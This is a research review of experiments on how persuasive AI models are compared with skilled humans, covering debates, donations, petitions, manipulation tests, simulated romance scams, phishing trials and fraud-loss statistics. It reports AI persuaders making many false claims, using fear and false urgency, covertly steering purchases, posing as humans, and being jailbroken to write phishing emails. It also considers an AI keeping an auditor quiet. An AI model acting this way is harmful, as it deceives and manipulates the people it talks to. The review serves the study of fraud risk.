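Unlike sales figures, experiments can isolate a persuader's ability by giving many persuaders the same task and randomly assigning people to them. Researchers have recently included AI models in these experiments, so they can now compare AI with the best human persuaders.

### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026 and found that AI out-persuades experts. In the first three, online participants rated how far they agreed with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

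Besides 132 ordinary online workers, the researchers recruited three groups of skilled persuaders. The first was 87 of the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The second was 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The third was 19 canvassers from a fundraising company, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations on the job.

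The table gives the average shift in opinion that each group achieved, compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

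For the last row, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more factual claims, but they were only 1.0 pp more persuasive than before, a difference that could easily be chance.

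AI was also better at winning over opponents. Among people who started out against the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% in the human groups. About half of the opponents who talked to an AI still didn't support the proposal, even though they had nothing to lose by changing their minds.

### How much individual skill mattered

These experiments measure how much individual persuaders change opinions, whereas no scam syndicate has published its takings by operator. Hackenburg and colleagues made 318 estimates of individual persuaders, counting the coached debaters twice. The highest, for a coached debater, was 9.9 percentage points, below the AI average of 13.9.

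Persuaders within the same group differed very little. The standard deviation was about 0.7 pp, so two picked at random would usually differ by less than a point. This figure is uncertain because most people had only about 8 to 25 conversations and the method pulls extreme scores towards the group's average. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance.

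If the spread is that small, talent explains only part of the tournament winners' success. A tournament that perfectly identified the top tenth would raise the average by only about 1.2 percentage points, but the winners beat the ordinary workers by 2.5 points. The winners also had better pay, four days' notice and about three hours of practice, which may account for the rest.

Ability made some difference among people. The coached debaters moved opinions about twice as far as ordinary workers did, a much smaller gap than the one between a chess champion and a casual player. The AI was clearly outside the human range, since its lead over the coached debaters was about six times the spread within a group. AI is therefore less constrained by whatever limits people in these conversations.

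### When the AI had to slow down

The most likely explanation is throughput, the amount of text or information a persuader can deliver in a given time. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second.

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI models write at human speed and length, averaging 55 words after a wait of 92 seconds. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 percentage points and a margin of error of about ±1.7 points.

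This result fits poorly with the proportional claim. An AI model has read far more than any debater and can recall it instantly, but it had no measurable advantage over the best-prepared humans once it had to write as little as they did. The capped AI was still about twice as persuasive as an ordinary person. It had also been instructed to supply plenty of information, and different instructions might suit short messages better. The cap changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

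The researchers think the AI won by making more factual claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when capped. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjustment for the number of claims, the AI no longer had a clear advantage.

The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people, and counting only the accurate ones predicted persuasiveness less well, at 75%. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims they heard was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up.

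The number of claims wasn't randomized, however, and whatever leads a persuader to make more claims may also improve the arguments. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that telling models to rely on information didn't make them more persuasive overall. It helped some models but cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20 to 11 percentage points. The number of claims is therefore a good explanation of AI's lead over the debaters, but a less certain explanation of persuasion in general.

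Even if more claims do persuade, the returns diminish, because persuasiveness rose with the logarithm of the number of claims. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 pp, which works out as

4.2 ÷ log₂(37/12) ≈ 2.6 pp for each doubling

Reading speed also limits how much an AI can tell someone in a conversation. Six or seven replies of 294 words come to nearly 2,000 words, and adults read roughly 240 words a minute, so reading probably took up about half of a 14-minute conversation. An AI that wrote twice as much would leave people little time to do anything but read. To present more claims than that, it would have to pack more into each sentence or keep people talking for longer.

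### Getting people to act

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and had either an AI or a professional canvasser ask for a donation to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a company that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023.

Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Much of the difference came from bigger gifts. The AI increased the share of people who donated by only 6.0 percentage points more than the canvassers did, but its donors gave about 13 pence more each.

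This is a better test than an opinion scale, but the canvassers were probably at a disadvantage because they usually talk to people, and typing took away their voice and presence. The participants had also only just received the money as a bonus, and giving some of it to sick or hungry children isn't clearly against anybody's interest.

Opinion experiments may also be a poor guide to what makes people act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. In the second of two experiments, AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

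The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Across 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. With so few versions, the true correlation could still be as high as about 0.5, but the second experiment found the same pattern with eight persuasion strategies. Supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, although it still added 16.2 pp. Combining all the strategies added 23.7 pp.

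The petition experiments also found that AI changed opinions mostly among people who disagreed, but got signatures mostly from people who already agreed. This fits the idea that fraud victims usually wanted something like the offer before the scammer approached them. A persuader that can push willing people into acting is dangerous to someone tempted by an investment, but would be less effective against an official who opposes what the AI wants.

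### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in the opinion experiments to rate the policies again, and 2,782 did. Five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably affected how much they gave.

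Earlier experiments in Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to an AI remained after a month. The issues and models differed, but together the results suggest that most of the effect of a single conversation fades within a few months.

This hardly matters to a scammer, because a victim who makes a bank transfer in the first hour has already sent the money when their doubts return. It matters more when an AI system needs someone's cooperation for a long time, such as an auditor who must keep quiet week after week. The system would have to keep persuading the auditor, and these experiments didn't test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or whether people tire of them.

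### Whether more capable models persuade better

If the proportional claim is right, persuasiveness should keep rising as models improve, but it seems to level off for short written messages. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) showed 25,982 Americans messages of 150 to 250 words written by humans or by one of 24 AI models. A model with 7 billion parameters was about as persuasive as the best commercial models of the time, which were probably at least 40 times larger. None of the models was significantly more persuasive than the human writers.

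According to the best-fitting curve, making the largest models a hundred times larger would add only about 1.25 percentage points. Larger models seemed to do better mainly because they more reliably wrote a coherent message on the right topic, and the best ones already did that every time. Messages were equally long whoever wrote them, so AI could not gain an advantage by writing more.

Conversation leaves more room for improvement. The 2025 experiments on conversational AI involved 76,977 British adults and 19 models. On average, models were 1.59 percentage points more persuasive for each tenfold increase in the computing power used in their initial training. If that trend continued, another 10 points would take about two million times as much computing power. That extrapolation is too long to be reliable, and it leaves out later training, which developers also use to make models more capable.

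That later training made a larger difference. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed in persuasive effect by 3.5 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict how a conversation would change someone's opinion, then used it to choose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each step. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 to about 9 percentage points, roughly the level of the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points.

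Choosing replies this way is a crude version of an AI simulating its target and using whichever argument works best. The better models gained little from it, which suggests that choosing between replies that are all fairly good doesn't help much. Predicting one person's reactions much more accurately might achieve more. The researchers estimate that combining the best model, instructions and training they tested would produce a shift of 15.9 percentage points (pp), or 26.5 pp among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of the claims in such conversations were inaccurate.

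Among newer models, persuasiveness doesn't clearly rise with general ability either. Chen and colleagues tested seven models on 19,145 people in two experiments in 2025. All the models in the first experiment changed opinions more than campaign advertisements did, whereas an older model had only matched them in an earlier study. Chen and colleagues conclude that gains in general capability made AI more persuasive.

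That may be right, but they compared a conversation of about seven turns with a video of 30 to 60 seconds. Their ranking of models also fits the conclusion poorly. When xAI's Grok 4 came out in July 2025, it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a difficult exam of expert knowledge. But in the second experiment, Grok 4 was the least persuasive of four models, with an effect of 11.8 percentage points, compared with 18.7 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

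Persuasiveness in conversation seems to rise slowly and unevenly with capability, and these experiments haven't found a level at which it stops rising. But they offer little evidence that a much more intelligent model would be correspondingly more persuasive. How developers train a model to talk has mattered at least as much as its capability.

### Tailoring the message

Experiments have found little or no benefit from tailoring AI messages to their targets, although people often fear that AI will persuade by learning everything about them. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 personal data on each participant, but its tailored political messages worked no better than generic ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear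 advantage for customised messages. The much larger experiments on conversational AI found an advantage that averaged only 0.43 percentage points and never exceeded 1 point by any method.

Tailoring may help a little more when the aim is a donation. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, wrote appeals for cancer charities tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and let participants donate a 10-cent bonus. Tailored appeals did better in the second of two experiments. In the first, appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse, so tailoring may make an appeal less effective when the persuader misjudges the reader.

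AI-written appeals also raised slightly more than human ones in both experiments. Every appeal had to fit within 280 characters, and a small gap is what one would expect under that limit if most of AI's advantage in conversation comes from volume.

None of this tailoring used much information. A romance scammer who has talked to a woman for six weeks knows about her divorce, her debts and what she wants to hear, and can choose a scam to match. Changing the tone of an argument about taxes for a 60-year-old conservative is a much weaker test of how much detailed knowledge could help a persuader.

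### Talking people into wrong answers

Fraudsters need people to believe false claims and lose out as a result. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to these conditions with a quiz. People earned money for correct answers while a persuader, either a paid human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right or the wrong answer to each question.

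People chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4% of the time when a human did. Many would have chosen it anyway, because people who took the quiz alone got only 70.2% right. Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 percentage points when arguing for wrong answers, about twice the 7.8-point drop caused by humans. A second model, DeepSeek v3, also beat the humans at promoting wrong answers, but its overall advantage was not statistically significant.

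Claude began the quiz about 13 percentage points ahead of the human persuaders, but its success rate fell by about a point with each question, while the humans' stayed level. After participants saw through one of Claude's false arguments, their compliance with its advice fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Seeing through a human's false argument made no difference to later compliance. A scam that lasts for weeks gives the target many chances to catch the scammer lying, so an AI scammer might lose part of its lead over human scammers.

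But people may not grow wary of an AI adviser until they see proof that it is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI adviser that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the adviser that had been right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that had been wrong 21%. Without feedback, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, no less often than the one that was always right.

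Fraudsters can fake that feedback, as they do with the investment app in a romance-baiting scam. The victim checks the adviser's record, as a careful person should, but the record is false. An AI scammer with such an app could probably keep the trust that Claude lost in the quiz.

### Manipulation and small sums of money

Google DeepMind has tested whether its Gemini 3 Pro model can manipulate people in areas where the harm could be serious. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India who discussed public policy, investments or health supplements with the model. A comparison group read one-sided arguments on cards.

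In the investment task, people believed they were testing a financial platform. They divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the United States) between a safe fund and a risky one, while Gemini promoted one of the two. They then decided whether to stake a real bonus of about a dollar on their choice. Gemini was more effective than the cards at changing how people divided the money and at getting them to stake the bonus. Its advantage was largest in finance and smallest in health.

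Some participants talked to a version of Gemini that was instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as fear, guilt and false urgency. Others talked to a version that had the same goal but no such instructions. The researchers counted these tactics in the policy conversations and found them in 30.3% of replies from the first version and 8.8% from the second. The two versions were about equally successful on most measures.

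Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less persuasion. Gemini may have used them mainly on people who were already resisting, which would make them look less effective than they are. A chatbot's warning about a government policy is also far less frightening than a caller who says the police are on their way. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that AI persuades by finding irresistible emotional tricks.

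The comparison with cards can't show how Gemini would do against a human salesman. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) also had no human persuader, but its shopping experiments show how much the stakes matter. The 2,012 participants chose a free e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly "sponsored". When an ordinary search page placed these titles near the top, 22.4% of participants chose one, compared with 61.2% when a chatbot was instructed to promote them. Most people didn't notice the steering, and five leading models were about equally effective at it.

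Participants could then swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between those the chatbot had persuaded and those who had used the search page. In a pilot, almost everyone took the cash when offered $2. The chatbot strongly influenced which of several similar books people picked, but had no detectable effect on whether they gave up a dollar to keep it.

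### Whether the advantage would carry over to fraud

Together, the experiments show that AI can beat the best human persuaders anyone has tested in text conversation. The AI wins by writing more, but this advantage would carry over to fraud because a scammer would have no reason to slow it down. The AI could also invent any number of facts, and the people in these experiments mostly couldn't tell false claims from true ones.

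But the requests were tiny, and the participants were willing because they had signed up for a paid study. The experiments therefore skip the engagement stage, where a scammer's targets can hang up or delete the message and where most scams fail. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to using AI to get people to act may be getting them into a conversation at all.

It is also unclear whether a large volume of information would help a fraudster. Many scams work by keeping the target from thinking, and 300 words of evidence every few seconds would give her more to question. But the effect may depend on why a large number of claims persuades people. If each argument adds a little weight, fear and hurry should weaken the effect, because a frightened person takes in fewer arguments. If people instead treat a long list of facts as a sign that the speaker knows the subject, the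 list might work even better on someone too rushed to examine it. We can't tell from the experts' contest which explanation is right.

How much an AI's ability to produce detailed answers would help a scammer probably depends on the scam. In a fake arrest, a few well-chosen details, such as the 22 bank accounts that Charlotte Cowles was told about, give the caller more authority than a long argument could. In a romance-baiting scam, the victim has weeks to ask questions about the investment, and the scammer needs a confident answer to each one. An AI could resolve doubts by answering in detail questions that would stump a worker copying from a script.

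The advantage may carry over best to people who have long relied on an AI assistant, the setting that looks least like ordinary fraud. Jones and colleagues found that people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, and that a record of correct answers helped the AI more than the humans. Those advisers had only a few short conversations to earn trust. An engineer who has worked with an AI assistant for a year has seen it be right thousands of times, so it wouldn't need to out-argue her to get her to follow bad advice. She might still check before handing over a password, because a mistake there would matter much more than a wrong quiz answer.

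## Trials in which AI plays the scammer

Most persuasion experiments with AI ask people for an opinion, a signature or a few pence. A few researchers have tested something closer to fraud by having AI imitate a scammer and counting how many people did what it asked. These researchers can't take anyone's money, so the AI only asks people to install an app, click a link or give away personal details.

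### Seven days with a stranger

Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed the scam-compound insiders, also tested whether AI could build the trust that a romance-baiting scam depends on. They told volunteers from a university community and its networks that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer spent a week texting a person and an AI on WhatsApp, for at least 15 minutes a day with each, without knowing that one partner was an AI. Both partners followed an agenda drawn from scammers' playbooks, but the researchers kept the conversations platonic.

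Twenty-two volunteers finished the week and rated how much they trusted each partner. The AI scored higher overall, by a margin that chance alone would produce about seven times in a thousand (p = 0.007). Its lead was clearest on emotional trust and how connected people felt. The differences in reliability and trust in online contacts could have been due to chance.

On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About 46% did so for the AI and 18% for the person, or roughly ten people against four. The strength of this evidence depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four who complied with the person also complied with the AI, then six people complied only with the AI and none only with the person. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. If nobody installed both, the split is ten to four, and chance would produce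 one at least that uneven about 18% of the time.

The person and the AI also recommended different apps: the person a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, each with its own excuse. People around a university may have more use for a productivity app. Swapping the apps for half the volunteers would have removed this doubt.

Ten of the 32 people who started the main study dropped out, for lack of time or interest. Everyone was assigned to chat with both the AI and a person, so the dropouts couldn't have left the AI with a keener group. But the people who stayed were probably those who enjoyed the chats most. If all ten had stayed and refused both requests, the compliance rates would have been about 31% for the AI and 13% for the person.

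The AI was compared with beginners who had six hours of training, whereas a scammer in a compound may have months of practice and face violence for missing a quota. Gressel and colleagues accept that real scammers would probably do better. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that AI can build trust better than a briefly trained person, but it doesn't show how AI would compare with the senior closers who take over when the money is at stake.

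The AI's messages were meant to be 10 to 30 words long, and it often waited minutes before answering, whereas it had beaten the champion debaters with long, instant replies. Volunteers praised it as a good listener, and one called its company "almost addictive". They sent it 70% to 80% of all their messages. The AI seems to have succeeded by giving constant, cheerful attention, which software can keep up without the fatigue people feel.

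The AI (mainly Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also made mistakes that should have exposed it. It forgot one volunteer's name and at times introduced itself again, but the volunteers accepted its apology for being forgetful. Some volunteers wondered whether it was an AI, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them convinced themselves it wasn't.

Once the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers picked the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. Or the volunteers may have found it much easier to choose between two partners than to become suspicious of one unprompted. If so, warning people that one of their contacts may be an AI could help them, although nobody tested whether the volunteers would have refused the app after such a warning.

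Another trial, reported in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), used a request closer to the one in the fake-agency calls. Researchers randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, each pairing one of three AI models with one of four sets of instructions. The chatbots built to draw out personal details succeeded, but no human interviewer took part, so the trial can't show whether a person would have done as well.

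### AI against a competent human email

The other trials mostly concern phishing, in which a scammer emails people to get them to open a link or give away a password. Researchers can send thousands of these emails and record every click. But a click is only the start of a scam, closer to engagement than to compliance, and an email doesn't allow the back-and-forth of a conversation.

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 trial that tested four kinds of phishing email on 101 people, recruited mainly through universities. Participants had agreed to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails. A generic email adapted from real spam drew clicks from 12% of recipients. The click rate was 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote without help, and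 56% for AI emails that humans could correct.

The trial was too small to show whether AI had caught up with human experts. Each group had only about 25 people, so the margin of error on the difference between AI and expert is about 28 percentage points either way, and the AI could be much better or much worse than the expert.

The AI and the experts also had different tasks. The AI wrote a separate email for each person, using a profile of that person's work and interests. The experts, who were the researchers themselves, wrote one email offering a place on a research project and sent it to their whole group. This single email did as well as the AI's two dozen individual ones. The offer suited a group of students and researchers, but would probably have failed with people outside research.

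A formatting error in the same trial shows how easily the figures could change. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the error extended the link over another 25 words, across several lines. Eight of the 11 people who received these emails clicked, compared with five of the 13 who got the email as intended. The gap could be due to chance, but without the faulty emails the experts' click rate would have been 38% instead of 54%.

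Heiding and colleagues also estimate that automation makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable. Since the AI and the expert had the same click rate, the gain must come from saved labour. The estimate is probably too high, because it counts half an hour of the expert's time for every recipient, although the expert wrote one email for the whole group.

A much larger trial, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), did find a difference between human and AI authors. The team sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. A senior researcher wrote 100 personal emails, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. AI models used the same sort of public information to write personal emails to another 3,310 employees.

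Recipients clicked in 24.2% of the researcher's delivered emails and 10.4% of the AI's. (The paper gives 10.0% for the AI because it divides by emails sent instead of emails delivered.) With 99 delivered emails, the researcher's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above the AI's rate.

The human clearly won, but against weak models. Czybik and colleagues ran small models locally, the largest with 14 billion parameters, instead of using more capable ones online. They did this to imitate a secretive attacker and protect employees' privacy. They regard the AI's result as a lower bound. In a small side test, ChatGPT produced better profiles of people than the local models did.

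*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) reports a smaller gap at another large university, where AI emails did about as well as human ones overall and better on one of three topics. So the phishing trials don't show AI far ahead of competent people, though the debates did. This fits the earlier finding that AI's advantage is small or absent in short written messages. A 150-word email leaves little room for whatever makes AI so effective in conversation.

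### Whether personal details help

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost triples the click rate, from about 4% for generic emails to 10%. But much of that gap comes from differences between the recipients. Personalised emails could go only to employees with some information about them online, while most generic emails went to employees without any.

The researchers also sent generic emails to several hundred employees who did have public information, which allows a fairer comparison. Of the 547 that arrived, 32 (5.9%) drew a click. Personalized AI emails to the same kind of employee drew clicks 10.4% of the time, about 1.8 times the generic rate. Part of that difference may come from the subject matter, since the personalized emails mostly offered things like conferences and collaborations, while the generic ones asked people to reset a password or answer a survey.

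The employees with the most information online were the hardest to fool. If AI could persuade people by learning all about them, these employees should have been the easiest. The table divides employees by the length of the profile that the AI compiled.

| Public information | Clicked on a personal AI email | Clicked on a generic email |
|---|---|---|
| Low or medium | 12.4% | 6.0% |
| High | 6.3% | 5.5% |

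Personalisation roughly doubled the click rate for people with little or moderate public information, but barely changed it for those with the most. Czybik and colleagues think that the models, when given more material, paraphrased it until the telling details disappeared. Their evidence is weak, because the emails typically reused 17% of the profile for the longest profiles and 18% for the others.

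People with long public profiles may also be senior academics who get many invitations and know what a real one looks like. They clicked on generic emails about as often as everyone else, so general caution isn't the explanation, but experience with invitations could be. A more capable model might do better if the problem is how the model uses a long profile, but not if it is the recipients' experience.

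In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at which details matter. They asked 180 American workers for facts about their jobs and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write each of them eight phishing emails using increasing amounts of this information. The workers knew the emails were fake and said what they would do with each one.

| What the AI knew | Said they would open the link | Average rating for convincingness (0 to 100) |
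|---|---|---|
| Employer | 31.9% | 56.6 |
| Also name and job title | 36.4% | 59.5 |
| Also duties | 36.3% | 60.7 |
| Also a colleague and a shared project | 43.0% | 64.3 |

The gain from the first row to the last is real but modest, especially since the workers had supplied the facts. An outsider would have to find them and would get some wrong. Mistakes made the emails less effective, as when one told someone to fetch lesson plans that the job didn't involve. So did requests that would normally come by another route, such as phone or office chat. Emails that mentioned a real colleague did best, at 47.3%, but the AI had decided when to mention one, so something else about those emails may have helped.

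More detail also changed what people who weren't persuaded said they would do. Among answers other than opening the link, reporting the email fell from 37% to 28%, while deleting it rose from 14% to 20%. This matters to an employer because deleting the email doesn't warn anyone else.

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-generated emails based on social media posts as less suspicious than real phishing emails. Weak personalisation was again associated with suspicion. Seven of the ten emails rated most suspicious had weak personal details, compared with two of the ten rated least suspicious.

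Personal details seem to help more here than in the political experiments, where tailoring added less than a percentage point. This is probably because knowing a voter's age helps a persuader adjust an argument, while a colleague's name in an email seems to show that the sender belongs to the organisation. Mercier's theory of vigilance predicts that people will look for such evidence. If so, the advantage goes to whoever has accurate inside information, however intelligent they are, and an AI assistant that already reads a company's emails would have plenty of it.

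The choice of story can matter more than personal details. In the hospital trial, the successful email was about holiday policy and could be written without researching individuals.

### Whether newer models do better

The proportional claim predicts that better models will get more people to comply with the same request. The best-known comparison over time comes from two trials with the same lead researcher. The first, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), tested emails written by OpenAI's GPT-4 on 112 people in 2023. According to Czybik and colleagues, up to 44% clicked on the AI emails, and up to 79% clicked on emails that humans wrote using psychological techniques.

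A year later, the AI and the human experts both had a rate of 54%. The AI's rate had risen by ten points, while the experts' had fallen by 25. Differences in the people and the emails are a more likely explanation for these changes than the AI improving and the experts getting that much worse in a year. The AI also had a richer profile of each person in the second trial, so even a real improvement needn't have come from a better model.

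Heiding and colleagues also judged that 71% of the AI emails in 2024 needed no changes, compared with 25% in 2023. This suggests the models had become more reliable at writing them, which would help a scammer who doesn't want to check every email. But the 2023 percentages are all multiples of 25, so they may come from a handful of emails. The researchers also graded the emails by their own idea of what is convincing instead of counting clicks.

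In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters journalists to send 268 emails, written by AI models from several companies, to 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked on a link. Heiding and Lermen call them "compromised", though they lost nothing and gave nothing away. One of them, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but the bank declined the payment.

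Meta's models drew eight clicks from 91 emails, xAI's Grok three from 83, and Claude one from 22. DeepSeek drew none from 40, and OpenAI's GPT none from 33. These numbers are not enough to rank the models. At the average rate of 4.5% per email, a set of 33 emails would have about a 22% chance of drawing no clicks. The emails also used different stories, and an offer of free coffee may attract more people than a better-written email about something else.

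The results across trials are at least compatible with the proportional claim. Small models did worse than a human writer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched one, and the later Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than people over a week of friendly texting. But the humans used for comparison, the requests and the amount of conversation also changed between trials, and any of these differences could have produced the same order. The models compared with humans in the German trial and in Heiding's and Gressel's trials all date from early 2025 or before, so these results are also a poor guide to what the best current models could do.

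A proper test of whether a new model persuades better than an old one would give both the same facts about similar people, have them use the same story, and count how many people comply. It would need thousands of people, because groups of 25 are too small to detect a rise in compliance from 10% to 12%.

### Why the rates can't be ranked

| Trial | Sample | Request | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
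| Gressel and colleagues | 22 volunteers, each with both partners | Install a harmless app | People with six hours' training | AI 46%, human 18% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 people, mainly from universities | Click a link | Expert template and generic email | AI 54%, expert 54%, generic 12% |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 university employees | Click a link | Personal emails by a researcher, and generic emails | AI 10.4%, human 24.2%, generic about 4% |
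| Heiding and Lermen | 108 older volunteers | Click a link | None | 11% of people, 4.5% of emails |
| Francia and colleagues | 180 American workers | Say whether they would open a link | AI emails with less detail | 31.9% with least detail, 43.0% with most |

The students' higher figures in the table don't establish that AI fools them far more easily than pensioners, because the older volunteers had no comparison group and didn't receive the emails that worked on the students. Some of the older volunteers also received up to three emails within a few days, which may have made them wary. Their 11% is the share who clicked at least once, so it isn't directly comparable to the German employees' 10.4%. Per email, the older volunteers clicked less than half as often as the employees.

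Participants also differed in what they knew beforehand. The German employees had received a warning and training material a week earlier, with instructions to delete anything suspicious. The students had signed up to receive emails based on their interests, so they were more or less expecting a message about their field. Even the generic email did about three times as well with them as with the German employees. The American workers knew that the emails they were judging were fake, but in more than a third of their answers they still said they would open the link.

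Comparing AI with a human within each trial avoids most of these problems, but the result then depends on who the human is. AI beat the beginners, tied with the template and lost to the researcher who had seven minutes for each email, and none of these people made a living from fraud.

The trials also stop before anyone pays, so Heiding and colleagues estimated profits using the rates at which visitors to ordinary commercial websites become customers, which ranged from 0.6% to 7.9% depending on the industry. At those rates, an email that 54% of recipients click on would bring in money from between 0.3% and 4.3% of them. A persuader who could get more of the people who click to pay would matter much more to a scammer than one who could get more people to click, because a 54% click rate can't even double.

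## Crime and payment records: AI's part and what stops the money

The trials in which AI plays the scammer end with a click or an installed app, so they don't measure financial losses. Police and bank records do, but they start with people who have already lost money. If AI had made fraudsters much more persuasive, a larger share of the people they contact should now be paying, or each victim should be paying more. The records are fairly good on losses per case, but the share who pay is hard to estimate because almost nobody counts the people who ignore scam messages.

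### Losses since chatbots spread

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records $20.9 billion in losses reported to the Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, about 85% of it from fraud. That is twice the total for 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. But reported losses grew faster before then, rising from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, or about 57% a year, compared with about 27% a year since. This shows that fraud can grow very quickly without chatbots, but it can't rule out an effect of AI, because the pandemic pushed people online in the earlier period.

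The centre received 859,532 complaints in 2024, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, and just over a million in 2025. Complaints rose by 17%, while the average loss per complaint rose by only 7%. The table uses the FBI's totals to split the change in total losses into these two parts for five types of fraud. The averages include complaints from people who lost nothing.

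| Type of fraud, 2024 to 2025 | Complaints | Average loss per complaint | Total losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | +52% | −14% | +32% |
| Business email compromise | +16% | −5% | +10% |
| Romance | +29% | +7% | +38% |
| Government impersonation | +87% | +5% | +97% |
| Lottery, sweepstakes and inheritance | +52% | +25% | +90% |

In business email compromise, a scammer poses as a boss or supplier to redirect a company's payment. In every row, complaints rose more than the average loss. The average investment loss fell overall only because it dropped from about $123,000 to $91,500 among people who were under 60 or gave no age. Among people aged 60 and over, it rose from $194,000 to $208,000.

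The FBI's figures can't show whether the extra complaints came from wider reach or better persuasion, because people don't report messages they never noticed.

One FTC figure looks more like a gain in persuasion. The share of people reporting a fraud who said they had lost money rose from 27% in 2023 to 38% in 2024, while the number of reports stayed about the same. That means there were roughly 40% more victims. Total losses rose by 25%, so the average victim lost about 11% less.

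A jump from 27% to 38% in one year is very large to be explained by scammers becoming more persuasive. People may have stopped reporting failed attempts as spam texts became routine. The FTC also pools reports from nearly 180 sources (The Spokesman-Review, *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*), so a change in what a few large sources send could move the share. A change in the mix of scams could also move it, because people who report a fake online shop have usually already paid it.

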